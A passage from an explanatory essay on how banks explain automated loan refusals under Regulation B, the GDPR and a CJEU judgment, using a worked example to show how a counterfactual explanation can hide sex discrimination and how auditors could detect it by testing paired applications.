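The second letter would probably not satisfy Regulation B, because it doesn't identify debt as a reason. The first might not satisfy the GDPR, because a list of three topics hardly explains how the bank used the data. Sending both would add one sentence and prevent most of these misunderstandings. The applicant still would not know that the bank has never tested whether its formula is calibrated for people it refuses.

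### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Companies have good reasons to prefer a counterfactual explanation, which tells a customer how different data would have changed the decision. It reveals no weights and no data about other customers, and it is as easy to write for a neural network as for a formula with three terms. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly because they don't require disclosing how the model works. The CJEU's judgment gives companies another reason, since a company that can satisfy a court with one sentence about different data may never have to argue about its trade secrets.

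The objection is that such a sentence can be true and still conceal an unlawful reason, as it did for the applicant who lost points for being born abroad. Suppose the constant in the loan formula is −3 for women and −2.5 for men, and the applicant is a woman. Her score is −1.4, and she needs an income of 44,000 euros. Her letter doesn't mention that a man with the same debt and time in his job would need only 39,000.

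The search might not expose this even if it could change every feature, including sex. Changing only her sex would raise the score to −0.9, which is still a refusal. If a change of category counts as a distance of 1, as in DiCE, then changing her sex and raising her income to 39,000 euros is a distance of 1.9, while raising only her income, to 44,000 euros, is a distance of 1.4. The search would still return the raise to 44,000 because it is the smaller change. An attribution that compared her with an otherwise identical man would show the −0.5.

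A list of principal reasons could also expose the discrimination, but barely. If half the people who just pass are men, the applicant's sex puts her 0.25 points behind their average. Sex would then rank fourth among the reasons, after debt, income and length of employment. A lender that knowingly discriminates is also unlikely to list sex as a reason in its letter to the applicant.

This is a reason to rely on more than letters. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need, and that auditors could test a system by comparing its inputs and outputs. Without seeing the formula, an auditor could enter the same application twice, once for a woman and once for a man, and would get different decisions at any income from 39,000 to just under 44,000 euros. The test would miss the difference in treatment if the bank had replaced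 sex with something closely related to it, such as past part-time work. Detecting that would require access to the bank's data, which data protection authorities can demand under the GDPR.

The letter can still help people find out they have something to complain about. The CJEU requires companies to explain which personal data they used, so a European bank that used the applicant's sex should have to tell her that as well as sending the sentence about 44,000 euros. She wouldn't learn how much her sex had counted, but she would know what to ask the authority to investigate.
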